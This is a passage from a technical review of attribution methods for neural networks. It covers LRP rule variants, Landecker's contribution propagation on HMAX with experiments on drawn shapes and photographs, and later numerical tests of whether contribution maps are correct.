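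In their paper on deep Taylor decomposition, Montavon and colleagues use a root point as the reference, meaning a nearby input where the score is zero. They give each input variable the derivative at the root point times the variable's difference from its value there. If the score is linear, these contributions add up to the full score, because the reference score is zero. They consider a root point good if it removes whatever made the score positive and changes as little else as possible.

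In the linear example without a bias, the score at (2, 1, 3) is 5, and the nearest root point is about (0.93, 0.29, 3.36). Relative to this point, the inputs contribute 3.21, 1.43 and 0.36. The contribution of x₃ is now positive, whereas it was negative relative to a baseline of zero. The shortest way to bring the score to zero is to lower x₁ and x₂ and raise x₃, so the actual x₃ is lower than at the root point, which increases the score. For a linear score, the nearest root always gives positive contributions, in proportion to the squares of the weights.

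The nearest root is harder to use in a deep network. Finding it requires a search that may fail, and for large networks the root often looks identical to the original image, so the difference between them is a poor explanation. Montavon and colleagues therefore choose a separate root point for each node, working down through the layers. These root points still affect the result, but a reader of the map no longer sees them as a single comparison image.

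### Relative LRP and the MNIST demonstration

Nyiri and Gibaru aim to remove the division entirely. They blame the plain rule's poor maps on small denominators, and they demonstrate the problem on a modified version of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They enlarged the images to 50 by 50 pixels, gave them uneven grey backgrounds, and trained a network with three fully connected layers of 256, 128 and 10 nodes, which reached 91 per cent accuracy on validation images. When they kept only the pixels that the plain rule ranked highest, these did not pick out the digit well. The maps for VGG-16 were also disappointing.

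Their formula for the plain rule has the flaw described at the start of this section. A node's output includes a bias, but the denominator of the share contains only the weighted sum of the children. The output in the numerator and the sum in the denominator can therefore differ by any factor. In a ReLU network without biases, they would be equal whenever the node is on, and each child would get exactly its own term, however close to zero the sum was. So in a ReLU network, small denominators can produce the enormous contributions that Nyiri and Gibaru describe only if the denominator leaves out a bias.

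Biases are therefore a likely cause of the bad maps, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Nyiri and Gibaru did not compare the maps with those of a network trained without biases, or repeat the calculation with the biases in the denominator. The grey backgrounds are another possible cause. The background in the original MNIST images is black, with a value of zero, so the plain rule can't assign it any contribution. On a grey background every pixel can contribute, and the contributions may be large and scattered even when the arithmetic is exact. Input times gradient has no denominators, so computing it for the same images would help to separate the two explanations. In a 2026 paper discussed earlier, the same researchers represent the biases by a constant input of 1, which removes the mismatch.

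Their new rule, Relative LRP, multiplies the child's term by the parent's contribution and divides by the number of children, M:

amount passed to U = f(U) · C(V)/M

A further factor depends on how many parents the child has. In a fully connected network, these counts are the same for every input and affect only the overall scale. The rule has no stabiliser to tune, and its values can't become arbitrarily large when the children's terms cancel.

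It also leaves out the division by V that made the plain rule exact. Each amount is therefore too large by a factor of V, apart from the constant, and routes through strongly active nodes count for too much. If we treat the linear example as fully connected, with weights of zero on the missing connections, the contributions at (2, 1, 3) are in the ratio 70 : 30 : −15. Rescaled to add up to the score, they are 4.12, 1.76 and −0.88, compared with the exact 6, 2 and −3. The same procedure gives 6, 2 and −3 for the collapsed network. If a hidden linear node is negative, the extra factor of V also reverses the sign of everything below it. This can't happen at a ReLU node, because its output is never negative.

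Nyiri and Gibaru state that Relative LRP obeys the conservation law up to a multiplicative factor. This is a weak guarantee, because any set of contributions with a nonzero total can be rescaled to sum to the score. In the linear example, the factor changes with the input.

Their comparison with the existing rules used a different, convolutional network with 98 per cent accuracy. They blacked out all but the highest-ranked pixels and measured how often the network still recognised the digit. They report that all the methods, including the plain rule, quickly passed 95 per cent as more pixels were kept. This result gives little reason to think that the plain rule's ranking was unusable, though relative LRP may well produce cleaner pictures.

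### Conservation in DynamicLRP and the Normalized Relevance Measure

*Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) presents DynamicLRP, one of two newer frameworks centred on conservation. It applies LRP to the elementary operations that a network's software records, such as matrix multiplication and addition. Existing tools attach rules to whole modules, so each new architecture needs new code. DynamicLRP's rules for 47 types of operation covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations recorded in 15 networks for images, text and sound.

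The software stores only the values it needs to compute gradients. An addition needs none, since its derivatives are always 1, but its LRP rule needs both of the numbers added. DynamicLRP leaves a placeholder, called a promise, at the addition and continues down the graph until it finds a stored value. It recomputes the missing numbers from there and completes the division. Lee and Millan Arias prove that this takes time of the same order as an ordinary backward pass.

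Conservation is meant to hold at every operation. To achieve this at additions, DynamicLRP divides by absolute values:

amount passed to a = C(a + b) · |a|/(|a| + |b|)

The two shares are never negative and always add up to 1, so an addition needs a stabiliser only if both numbers are zero. If the software records a bias as a separate addition, splitting by these shares also gives the bias its own part. In the biased network at (2, 1, 2.001), the addition combines a weighted sum of 0.001 with a bias of 1. It passes −0.001 to the weighted sum and −1 to the bias. Dividing the −0.001 with the plain rule then gives x₃ and x₁ the correct −2.001 and 2.

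The two numbers in that addition have the same sign. When the signs differ, the rule reproduces Bach and colleagues' counterexample, in which shares ignore sign. For example, 3 and −1 add to 2. If that result contributes 2, the rule gives 1.5 to the 3 and 0.5 to the −1, so the −1 appears to support a result it lowered. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, add the output of nearly every block to its input, so this rule affects much of the map.

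For linear layers, Lee and Millan Arias derive the epsilon rule from a first-order expansion around an all-zero reference. Their general formula divides by the difference between the node's value at the datum and its value at the reference. For a linear node with a zero reference, that difference is the sum without the bias, but their final formula divides by the full sum plus ε. The final formula is safer in practice, since dividing by the sum without the bias would bring back the contributions of 2,000. However, the bias and the stabiliser then absorb part of the total, so conservation at each operation is only approximate unless one tracks both. Lee and Millan Arias report no measurement of this error. Their experiments test how well the maps rank pixels and words, which does not require conservation.

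Xiong and colleagues make conservation exact by construction in the Normalized Relevance Measure, their theory of routes through a network. They start with an unnormalised amount for each connection, then divide each parent's amounts by their sum. The resulting shares add up to 1, whatever rule produced the amounts. The score is also normalised to 1, so each contribution is a fraction of the score and can be compared across layers.

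The epsilon rule doesn't fit easily into this scheme. Its shares add up to |V|/(|V| + ε), which differs from node to node, and Xiong and colleagues point out that rescaling the final contributions would break the layer-by-layer structure of the calculation. Normalising the shares in each node just restores the plain shares, because all the children have the same denominator and dividing by the total cancels it, including ε. Xiong and colleagues instead add ε to each child's term before they normalise. For node c without a bias at (2, 1, 2.001), ε = 0.01 changes the terms to 2.011 and −1.99, and their sum from 0.001 to 0.021. The shares are 95.8 and −94.8, and the inputs contribute 4.09, 2 and −0.10. The total is exactly 5.999, but x₃ has lost even more of its contribution than under the epsilon rule.

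The framework also requires the terms in every node to have a positive sum. This prevents division by zero but still allows a sum as small as 0.001. Xiong and colleagues allow users to ignore biases by passing no relevance to them. In the biased network, this would again produce the shares of 2,001 and −2,000 unless the chosen rule or the stabiliser prevented it. At x₃ = 1.5, where c is positive only because of its bias, the positive-sum condition fails and the measure is undefined.

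To show why normalisation matters, Xiong and colleagues built sequences of 100 time steps in which only step 80 determines the answer, and trained a recurrent network that classified all of them correctly. A recurrent network applies the same layer at each step, so early inputs pass through it many more times than late ones. Using the rule with α = 1.5 and β = 0, they found that the normalised version gave step 80 the highest relevance, while relevance in the unnormalised version exploded at the early steps. With these settings the shares add up to 1.5, so the total relevance grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step back, or about 4 × 10¹⁷ over 100 steps. The experiment clearly shows what goes wrong when shares don't add up to 1, but setting α = 1 would have avoided the problem without a new framework.

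*Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, gives an example where conservation holds exactly but the explanation is still arbitrary. It studies networks that represent data in curved space, which often multiply a vector of numbers by a scaling factor that depends on the vector's length. One conserving rule leaves half of the relevance with the numbers as it arrived and divides the other half, the factor's part, in proportion to their squares. If the numbers are 3 and 4 and all the relevance, 1, arrives at the first, the rule gives them 0.68 and 0.32. If the network performs the same scaling in two smaller steps, the rule applies twice and gives 0.52 and 0.48. The paper proposes giving all the relevance to the numbers and none to the factor, which leaves 1 and 0 regardless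 of the number of steps.

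## The original experiments on drawn shapes and photographs

Landecker tested contribution propagation on four sets of images. Two contained drawn shapes, so he could say in advance which parts of a picture the network ought to use. The other two contained photographs, where nobody knew the right explanation and he used the maps to find out what the network was doing. The 2013 paper has one experiment of each kind, both on HMAX, and the dissertation adds one more of each.

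### Telling ∨ from ∧

In the first task, the linear/max network (its layers are listed in the section on max-pooling) had to separate images containing a ∨ (positive) from images containing a ∧ (negative). Landecker generated 20 training images of each kind. He put the shape at a random position, rotated it by up to 5 degrees either way, and made it up to 20 per cent larger or smaller. The background was 1/f noise, a random texture in which coarse variations are stronger than fine ones. Only the shape was related to the image's class.

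The SVM at the top received only two values, one for each shape, so it had only two weights to learn.

The test images contained a ∨ and a ∧ together, along with other shapes that the network had never seen. Although such an image has no correct class, it has a correct explanation, in which the ∨ raises the score, the ∧ lowers it and the other shapes have no effect. Landecker coloured each pixel red for a positive contribution, blue for a negative one and grey for none, with stronger colours for larger amounts. His published maps match the correct explanation, with the ∨ in red, the ∧ in blue and the rest of the image in grey, although the colours are patchy within each shape.

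He judged the maps by eye and gave no numbers. A useful measure would have been the fraction of the total contribution, ignoring signs, that fell on the ∨ and the ∧. He could have calculated it easily because he had drawn the shapes and knew which pixels belonged to them.

The network's layout also guarantees much of this result. Each C2 node passes its whole contribution to the S2 node with the best match, and that node takes input from only a 5 by 5 block of C1 nodes, which covers 12 by 12 positions in the S1 layer. Pixels outside the two winning windows therefore get exactly zero, whatever rule divides the contributions inside them. The other shapes stay grey as long as the best matches are at the real ∨ and ∧. If the best match for ∨ had been at one of the other shapes, a correct map would have coloured that shape red.

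For the same reason, the test can't show that contributions are better than gradients. The gradient is zero outside the same two windows, because a slight change to a pixel there doesn't affect the score. Dividing the contributions equally inside the windows would produce a red block and a blue block instead of coloured lines, but the colours would still be on the right shapes.

Landecker presents the maps as empirical support for Theorem 3, but they are better evidence that his Matlab code worked and that the network had learned the intended task. Theorem 3 is already proved, so it doesn't need empirical support, and it covers only linear networks.

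### HMAX and its share rule

HMAX also alternates S and C layers. Its C nodes take a maximum, like those of the linear/max network, but its S nodes compute a radial basis function (RBF), which measures how close the children's values are to a stored pattern P₁, P₂, and so on:

V = exp(−β[(U₁ − P₁)² + (U₂ − P₂)² + …])

The value is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards zero as the differences grow, with β setting how quickly it falls. Serre, Oliva and Poggio (2007), in *A feedforward architecture accounts for rapid categorization*, call this bell-shaped tuning and use it to model cells in the visual cortex that respond best to a particular edge or shape. Landecker and colleagues based their network on this model but used fewer layers.

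| Layer | What each node computes | Number of nodes |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Similarity of an 11 by 11 pixel patch to an edge pattern | 64 maps of 128 by 128, for 8 orientations, 2 phases and 4 scales |
| C1 | Largest S1 value over both phases and a 5 by 5 neighbourhood | 32 maps of 64 by 64 |
| S2 | Similarity of a 7 by 7 block of C1 nodes, at all 8 orientations, to a stored pattern | One 32 by 32 map for each pattern and scale |
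| C2 | Largest S2 value for one pattern, at any position and scale | One per pattern |
| Classifier | Linear SVM without a bias | One |

A procedure called imprinting creates the S2 patterns from training images. The network processes an image through the C1 layer, and the experimenter stores the C1 values from one region as a pattern. An S2 node therefore measures how closely part of a new image resembles that region of the training image.

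The RBF isn't additive, so the usual share formula, f(U)/V, doesn't apply. Landecker and colleagues wanted children that came closer to their targets to receive more, and they chose this rule:

share of Uᵢ in V = exp(−β(Uᵢ − Pᵢ)²) / (sum of exp(−β(Uₖ − Pₖ)²) over all the children)

Suppose β = 1 and the node has two children. The first matches its target exactly and the second is off by 1. Their weights are e⁰ = 1 and e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, which add up to 1.37, so the shares are 0.73 and 0.27.

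The shares always add up to 1, so the rule conserves the score. The denominator stays positive even when the match is so poor that V is almost zero, because the rule divides by exponentials, which are always positive, and never by V.

But the rule is a chosen weighting, not an exact split of the node's value. In the example, the two weights add up to 1.37, while V is only 0.37, because an RBF multiplies the weights (1 × 0.37 = 0.37) and the rule treats them as if the node had added them. Landecker acknowledges that this is an additive explanation of a non-additive function, and that his theorems formally don't cover it.

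Other divisions of the same node are at least as defensible. One can compute an RBF in two steps, adding up the terms −β(Uᵢ − Pᵢ)² and then taking the exponential of the sum. Both steps are additive in Landecker's sense, so his general formula applies. The terms in the example are 0 and −1, so the first child gets a share of 0/−1 = 0 and the second gets −1/−1 = 1. One can also use a perfect match, where the node's value is 1, as the baseline. The second child's error then lowers the value by 0.63.

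| Method | Child that matches | Child that is off by 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landecker's RBF rule | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| General formula, in two steps | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Change from a perfect match | 0 | −0.63 | −0.63 |

The first two methods both conserve the node's value but rank the children in opposite orders. The RBF rule fits the intuition that a match deserves credit. The two-step result is hard to accept because it gives all the credit to the child that matched badly. The third method also makes sense, but it explains why the match fell short, whereas the RBF rule is meant to explain why the node responded at all.

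Under this rule, contributions also no longer correspond to input times gradient. At an exact match the bell curve is flat, so the derivative with respect to the first child is zero, and input times gradient would assign nothing to the child that Landecker's rule favours. The maps for HMAX are therefore different in kind from those for the linear/max network, and the algebra that supports the linear/max maps doesn't apply to them.

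### How the rule behaves in the trained network

With Landecker and colleagues' settings, the rule splits an S2 node's contribution almost equally among its 7 × 7 × 8 = 392 children. The researchers scaled both the list of children's values and the stored pattern to a length of 1, and set β to 5. All the C1 values are positive, so the squared differences between the two lists add up to at most 2. Multiplying by β raises this limit to 10, or an average of about 0.026 per child. A child with this average difference has a weight of 0.97, compared with 1 for a perfect match.

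A few children can differ by much more than the average. For a child's weight to fall below one half, its squared difference must exceed 0.139, and at most 14 of the 392 children can differ that much, even in the worst match. The S2 nodes that the C2 layer selects are the best matches in the image, so they should have fewer such children. Nearly every child therefore receives about 1/392 of the contribution.

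The maps are much coarser than they look. Given the sizes and spacings of the filters, a block of 7 by 7 C1 nodes covers a window about 43 pixels wide in a 256 by 256 image. The rule spreads an S2 node's contribution almost evenly over the C1 nodes in that window, including those that detected no edge where the stored pattern has none either. A map can therefore show which windows contributed to the score, but little about which lines inside a window produced the match.

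This is a flaw in only some applications of the rule. A larger β would favour the closest matches more strongly. With β = 500, for example, a child with a squared difference of 0.005 would have a weight of only 0.08. But β also controls how the S2 node responds, so changing it to make the map would mean either explaining a different network or departing from the published rule.

### Telling L from inverted L

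Landecker ran another test on drawn shapes to check that the approximation for RBF nodes had not made the explanations untrustworthy. The positive class was an L and the negative class an inverted L. He again used random positions, rotations of up to 5 degrees and a background of 1/f noise. He imprinted two S2 patterns, one from the area around the corner of each shape, and trained the SVM on ten images of each class.

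Each test image contained nine shapes in a 3 by 3 grid, including one L and one inverted L. All the test images had scores near zero. Landecker displayed the contributions in the S2, C1 and S1 layers and in the pixels, so readers can follow them down through the network. In the final map, the region around the L's corner is red, the region around the inverted L's corner is blue, and everything else is green, which means no contribution in this experiment.

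He interprets the map as an explanation of the network's uncertain prediction, since the two shapes make almost equal contributions of opposite sign to the score. This describes the prediction fairly, but conservation requires the positive and negative contributions to nearly cancel whenever the score is near zero, so their balance is not evidence that the map puts them in the right places.

The positions aren't strong evidence for the RBF rule either. With only two C2 nodes, all contributions again end up in two windows. The RBF shares are always positive, so every contribution passed down from the L detector has the same sign as the detector's own contribution. If the SVM gave the L detector a positive weight and the other detector a negative one, the first window had to be red and the second blue under any rule with positive shares. An equal split would have produced nearly the same picture,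 because the RBF rule splits contributions almost equally at the S2 layer.

Testing the rule itself would require looking inside a window. One could, for example, erase each arm of the L in turn and measure how far the detector's value fell. If erasing one arm had a much larger effect than erasing the other, but the map gave both the same contribution, the map would be a poor guide to what produced the match. Landecker doesn't report such an experiment.

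### Chairs and dalmatians

In the first experiment on photographs, Landecker and colleagues trained HMAX to separate chairs (positive) from dalmatians (negative). They used 60 images of each from Caltech101, a standard collection of photographs in 101 categories. They randomly split each category into 30 training and 30 test images, and repeated this ten times. The S2 layer had 1,000 patterns, imprinted from random regions of the training images.

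The network classified an average of 94 per cent of the test images correctly over the ten splits, with a standard deviation of 3 points. An SVM with a bias reached 93 per cent, so leaving out the bias to simplify the explanations did not reduce accuracy.

Many of the maps look sensible, with blue on the dalmatian or red on the chair. Others show that the network got the right answer largely from the background. In one, the background has a texture much like the dalmatian's coat, which makes the mistake easy to understand. In another, dark red appears over the background of a chair, and Landecker and colleagues could not tell why the network treated it as evidence for a chair, or perhaps against a dalmatian.

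To estimate how common this was, they looked through the maps for 60 test images for correct classifications in which the background appeared to contribute more than the object. They found 5, but call the count subjective because they had no measure of how surprising a map was. Even if every judgement was right, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 4 to 18 per cent.

The count is also hard to interpret without a baseline. A map that spread its contributions evenly over the whole photograph would give the background more than the object whenever the object filled less than half the picture. Outlining each object would have made it possible to compare the object's share of the contributions with its share of the area.

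Unlike the drawn shapes, these photographs don't come with a known explanation. A red background could mean that the network had learned to recognise backgrounds, which the researchers suggest is a sign of chance correlations in the data or deficiencies in the network. The map could also be wrong, since the HMAX version of the method has a weakness that could produce a red background.

An RBF's value is always positive, so every C2 node makes a contribution, even if nothing in the photograph looks much like its pattern. Suppose two C2 nodes each have a value of about 0.5 in every photograph, and the SVM gives them weights of 1 and −1. Their contributions cancel, so they don't help distinguish the classes. But the map would still show a contribution of about 0.5 in the window where the first pattern matched best and about −0.5 in the window where the second did. If those windows were in the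 background, the map would make the background look important.

An SVM would give little weight to features that never vary. A feature that varies slightly around a high average is more likely to cause the baseline problem, because the map displays its whole value and not just the part that separates one photograph from another. Subtracting each feature's average over the training images before multiplying by its weight would remove the constant part and show whether the dark red background remains without it.

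The number of features also makes individual regions harder to interpret. If the 1,000 winning windows were spread evenly over the image, each pixel would be inside about 28 of them. A pixel's colour is the sum of their effects, so a region may be pale because no important pattern matched there or because large positive and negative contributions cancelled.

### The image with both objects

Landecker and colleagues also edited a photograph to contain both a dalmatian and a chair. The network classified it as a dalmatian. On the map, the dalmatian is deep blue and the chair is yellow and light red, which means the network found evidence for both classes but more for the dalmatian.

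This result is more impressive than the results on drawn shapes. The network has 1,000 patterns, each of which can match best at any position, so its layout doesn't guarantee that the two objects get the right colours. The researchers also knew where the objects were because they had put them there. The main limitation is that they show only one such image, so we can't tell how often the maps for other images would be wrong.

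Comparing the score before and after the edit would have provided a further check. If the map gave the chair a positive contribution, adding the chair should usually have raised the score. The increase need not equal the contribution on the map, because the patterns that match the chair best already had their best matches elsewhere in the photograph before the edit. The chair adds only the difference between the new match and the old one. Similarly, in the earlier pool with values of 5 and 4.9, the winning child passes on 5, but removing it would lower the output by only 0.1.

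The researchers expected the objection that 30 training images per class are too few, and replied that this is a common way to benchmark vision systems on Caltech101. If their network could do well partly by using backgrounds, high accuracy on this benchmark may not show that a system recognises objects. This question matters whether or not each map is right, but the maps alone aren't enough to answer it. That would require testing the same network on chairs and dalmatians against new backgrounds.

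### Animals and blurry backgrounds

Landecker's final application of contribution propagation used AnimalDB, a dataset that had helped to make HMAX well known. Half of its 1,200 photographs contain an animal, and the task is to identify them. Serre and colleagues showed the photographs to 24 people for 20 milliseconds each, and after a short gap followed each one with a pattern of noise. They chose this timing because it gives the visual system little time for feedback, which their model leaves out. The model was right 82 per cent of the time and the people 80 per cent.

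The people and the model also tended to agree about individual photographs. Serre and colleagues divided the animals into four groups by distance from the camera, and the correlations between human and model responses ranged from 0.60 to 0.84. They took these results as support for HMAX as a model of rapid recognition in the human brain.

Landecker's version of HMAX reached about 78 per cent. In some of his maps the evidence for an animal comes from the animal itself, but in others most of it comes from the background, so he looked more closely at the photographs. Many of those with animals had blurry backgrounds, while those without animals tended to be in focus everywhere. Professional photographers often photograph animals this way, so a network could do well on the task by detecting the blur.

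Serre and colleagues had selected the animal-free photographs so that neither people nor the model could rely on simple cues. Half showed natural scenes and half artificial ones. This precaution evidently didn't remove the difference in focus.

Researchers studying human vision found the same problem without contribution maps. The 1,200 photographs came from the Corel database, a commercial library of stock images, according to slides on MIT OpenCourseWare for a talk about the model. *Animal Detection in Natural Images* (Zhu, Drewes and Gegenfurtner, 2013) describes Corel's animals as centred and sharply focused, in front of mostly blurry backgrounds. The pictures without animals are mostly landscapes that are sharp throughout.

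Drewes, Huebner and colleagues, in *How Natural are Natural Scenes?*, show that a simple program can exploit this. Their classifier used only the strength of coarse and fine detail at different orientations and positions in the picture, and reached 78 per cent on Corel photographs. The most useful information was in the upper half of the picture, where the background was often out of focus, and the centre was less informative. On a new set of photographs, the Tübingen Natural Image Database, the classifier still reached 73 per cent, but the useful information was mainly at the centre and along the lower border.

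These findings make Landecker's interpretation much more plausible, because the backgrounds differ and a classifier with no knowledge of animals can use the difference. But they don't establish that his network used it. He shows a handful of maps and doesn't report how many of the 1,200 photographs the network classified from their backgrounds. A network can also fail to use a cue that helps another program.

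He could have tested the interpretation with the maps he already had. If the network relied on the same information as the simple classifier, the average of the maps for all the animal photographs should show more positive contribution in the upper half than at the centre. A few selected examples can't show such a pattern, because one can usually find a photograph with red in some part of the background.

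### What the animal maps imply about human vision

Landecker concludes that if some of HMAX's accuracy comes from blurry backgrounds, then matching human accuracy on these photographs is weaker evidence that it works like the visual cortex. He adds that, judging by the maps, his own implementation doesn't appear to use the same logic as mammals.

The first point is well supported. In *Animal detection in natural scenes*, Wichmann, Drewes and colleagues (2010) tested whether people use the overall balance of coarse and fine detail to detect animals, and found that human performance hardly depended on it. So a computer that relied on this balance could match people's accuracy without using their method.

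But Wichmann and colleagues also suggest that the photographers make the task easier for people by separating the animal from its surroundings. The same photographs could then be easy for both people and HMAX, though for different reasons. This might explain some of the agreement Serre and colleagues found between human and model responses, but these studies didn't measure how much.

Landecker's second point depends more on the maps being right. It also concerns a smaller network than the one Serre and colleagues compared with people. The larger network had extra layers of S and C units and about 10 million units in total. The smaller network might have used the backgrounds either more or less than the larger one did.

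Blurring the background of a picture without an animal and running HMAX again could help show whether the fault lies in the network or in the explanation. If the score moved towards "animal", the network would be using the blur, as the maps suggest. If the score hardly changed across many such pictures, the red backgrounds would more likely come from the share rule or the zero baseline. One could also use the All Natural Images Database, from which Zhu and colleagues cropped pictures with and without animals out of the same scenes, so that the background does not reveal whether an animal is present.

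## Later tests of whether contribution maps are right

Landecker judged most of his maps by eye. Researchers have since developed numerical tests, mostly for LRP and gradient-based methods, and some of the results apply to his method. On networks of linear, ReLU and max nodes, contribution propagation equals input times gradient when biases are counted as children, so a test of one is also a test of the other. Tests of LRP apply only when they use the plain rule or a rule very close to it.

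### Removing inputs in order of contribution

If a map correctly identifies the pixels that produced a score, destroying those pixels should make the score fall quickly. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned*, built a test on this idea, which they call region perturbation:

1. Compute the map for the predicted class and use it to rank regions of 9 by 9 pixels.
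2. Replace every pixel in the top region with a random value and record the new score.
3. Continue down the ranking until 100 regions, or 15.7 per cent of the image, are gone.
4. Average the fall in the score over all the steps and all the images.

The tests used 5,040 photographs from each of three collections, repeated the random replacements ten times, and compared each method with a random ranking. A larger average fall in the classifier's score means the map ranked the important regions higher.

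For example, the linear score 3x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ is 10 at the input (1, 4, 1), and the contributions are 3, 8 and −1. If we remove two inputs by setting them to zero, the measure is the average fall in the score, including the fall of zero at the starting point.

| Ranking | Order of removal | Scores | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| By contribution | x₂, x₁ | 10, 2, −1 | 6.33 |
| By gradient | x₁, x₂ | 10, 7, −1 | 4.67 |

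The contributions necessarily do best on this test, because setting an input of a linear score to zero lowers the score by exactly that input's contribution. If removing an input instead meant setting it to 3, removing x₁ would raise the score by 6. Every removal test therefore has its own baseline, and a map can do badly simply because it uses a different one.

In the experiment, LRP did best on all three collections. Deconvolution, an older backward method that discards negative amounts, came second, and the size of the gradient came last. Samek and colleagues ran LRP with α = 2 and β = −1, and with the epsilon rule at ε = 0.01 and ε = 100. The epsilon rule did slightly better.

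This is only indirect evidence for contribution propagation. The setting ε = 0.01 is probably close to the plain rule, but ε = 100 is not. The networks also had normalisation layers, which are neither linear nor max-pooling. The gradient maps aren't a substitute for input times gradient either, because they left out the sign of each derivative and did not multiply it by the pixel's value.

A later experiment by Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, included input times gradient and tested three networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each method, they replaced the 30 patches with the highest average contributions with patches from a blurred copy of the photograph, then measured how far the predicted probability fell. It fell substantially more for several LRP variants than for the gradient, input times gradient or integrated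 gradients (which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline). Two of the networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, consist of linear, ReLU and pooling nodes, so this result counts directly against contribution propagation as a way to rank patches.

The blurring may account for part of the difference. Blurring a patch of uniform colour changes nothing, so it can't lower the score, but input times gradient may still give the patch a large contribution if its colour is far from zero. Patches with sharp edges change the most, which favours methods that highlight edges. One method that did well was guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but drops negative values at every ReLU on the way back. Its maps hardly depend on the upper layers of the network, as the next group of tests shows.

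### Unfamiliar images and spare evidence

The usual objection to removal tests is that they create images unlike any in the training data. A score might then fall because the image is unusual, even if the removed pixels were unimportant. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) shows examples in which deleting pixels, blurring them or replacing them with an average colour leads a network to predict an unrelated class. It also reports that existing tests often distinguish poorly between valid maps and randomly generated ones, which is a more serious problem when ranking two reasonable methods.

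Samek and colleagues deliberately used unrealistic replacements. They counted a region as important if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowered the score, and they worried that a model for generating realistic patches would add its own biases to the test. Binder and colleagues used blurring as a compromise, since it removes texture but keeps the colours. They accept that the images are still partly implausible and that different replacements give different results, but argue that the test at least measures a property of the trained network people actually use.

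For weather and climate data, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* suggests changing physically connected variables together, so that the altered input remains a possible state of the atmosphere. This is sensible, but it tests the contribution of a whole group and can't check how a map divides that contribution among its variables.

Unfamiliar images can also affect the map itself. In the 2017 experiment, gradient maps from one network trained on MIT Places photographs initially beat a random ranking on other photographs from that collection, but did worse than random on photographs from SUN397. Samek and colleagues suggest that the network's derivatives are unreliable on images outside its training data, and that LRP is less affected because it gives global explanations. But LRP's plain rule can't have this advantage on ReLU and max networks, because there it multiplies those same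 derivatives by the input.

A removal test can give a poor result for a map that describes the computation correctly. Suppose the score is max(a, b) + c, where a and b are the 5 and 4.9 of the earlier pool and c = 1. Winner-take-all assigns a, b and c contributions of 5, 0 and 1, so the test removes a and then c. The score goes from 6 to 5.9 to 4.9, because b becomes the maximum once a is gone. The Shapley values are 2.55, 2.45 and 1, so the test removes a and then b, and the score goes from 6 to 5.9 to 1. The average fall from 6 across the three scores is 0.4 for winner-take-all and 1.7 for the Shapley values, although the 5 in the original score came from a. Recomputing the map after every removal would solve this problem, since b would have the largest contribution once a was gone.

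Researchers can also remove hidden nodes instead of pixels, including nodes from whole channels. A channel is a set of nodes that detect the same feature at different places. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) calculated the contributions of hidden channels in ResNet-50 and looked for groups of channels that contribute together. Removing 2 per cent of the channels, chosen from the two groups most associated with the class "black widow", greatly reduced the network's accuracy on that class but left the other classes largely unaffected. Across classes, groups based on contributions were better than groups based on activations for choosing which channels to remove.

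The result supports the general idea that a node's contribution is more informative than its activation, but it doesn't directly support Landecker's formula, because Melander and colleagues used integrated gradients for their main analysis. They describe activation times gradient, which equals a hidden node's contribution in a linear/max network, as prone to noisy fluctuations.

### Randomising the network's weights

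A map that stays the same when the network's weights change can't explain what those weights compute. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps depend on the weights by replacing those of a trained network with random numbers, layer by layer from the top down. After each step they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals. They used Inception v3, a large network for photographs, and smaller networks for pictures of clothes and handwritten digits.

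The gradient maps changed when layers were given random weights, as they should, but the guided backpropagation maps did not change however many layers were randomized. With input times gradient, the outline of a bird was still visible in its map after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The maps from before and after randomization also ranked the pixels similarly when the signs of the contributions were ignored. When the signs were included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

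The outline remains because it comes from the image. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 9 and 10. With weights of 1, −2, 2 and −1, they contribute 0, 0, 18 and −10. With random weights of −2, 1, 1 and 1, they contribute 0, 0, 9 and 10. Both maps highlight the last two pixels, but the final pixel changes from evidence against to evidence for. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this explanation by multiplying images by random vectors, which left the images' structure visible.

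They also trained networks on data with randomly shuffled labels. These networks had to memorise the training images, reaching more than 95 per cent accuracy on them but doing no better than guessing on new ones. For handwritten digits, the input-times-gradient maps still showed the digit clearly, but many of the signs changed. So a recognisable object in a contribution map is weak evidence that the network recognised it. The useful information is in the signs and relative sizes of the contributions, which are hard to judge by eye.

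Contribution propagation passes the weight-randomisation test if the comparison includes signs. But the test is easy to pass, and a map that responds to every weight can still divide the score badly. For example, the faulty rule that sets undefined shares to zero also depends on the weights, so randomising them would change its maps too.

### Why positive-only rules ignore the upper layers

Several LRP rules fail the randomisation test. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) traced the failure to shares that can't be negative, a restriction the plain rule doesn't have. Suppose every layer has two nodes, and each node passes 60 per cent of its contribution to the node directly below it and 40 per cent to the other. The table follows two explanations down through three such layers, one starting with all the contribution at the node for "cat" and the other with all of it at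 the node for "dog".

| Layers passed | Explanation of "cat" | Explanation of "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

Each layer averages the contributions from the layer above, so after a few layers the two maps are almost the same. The product of the layers' share matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same map. Sixt and colleagues prove that long products of non-negative matrices approach rank one under mild conditions.

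Negative shares can keep the explanations for a cat and a dog distinct. With shares of 2 and −1 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, the explanations after three layers would be (14, −13) and (−13, 14), which contain large numbers but still differ from each other.

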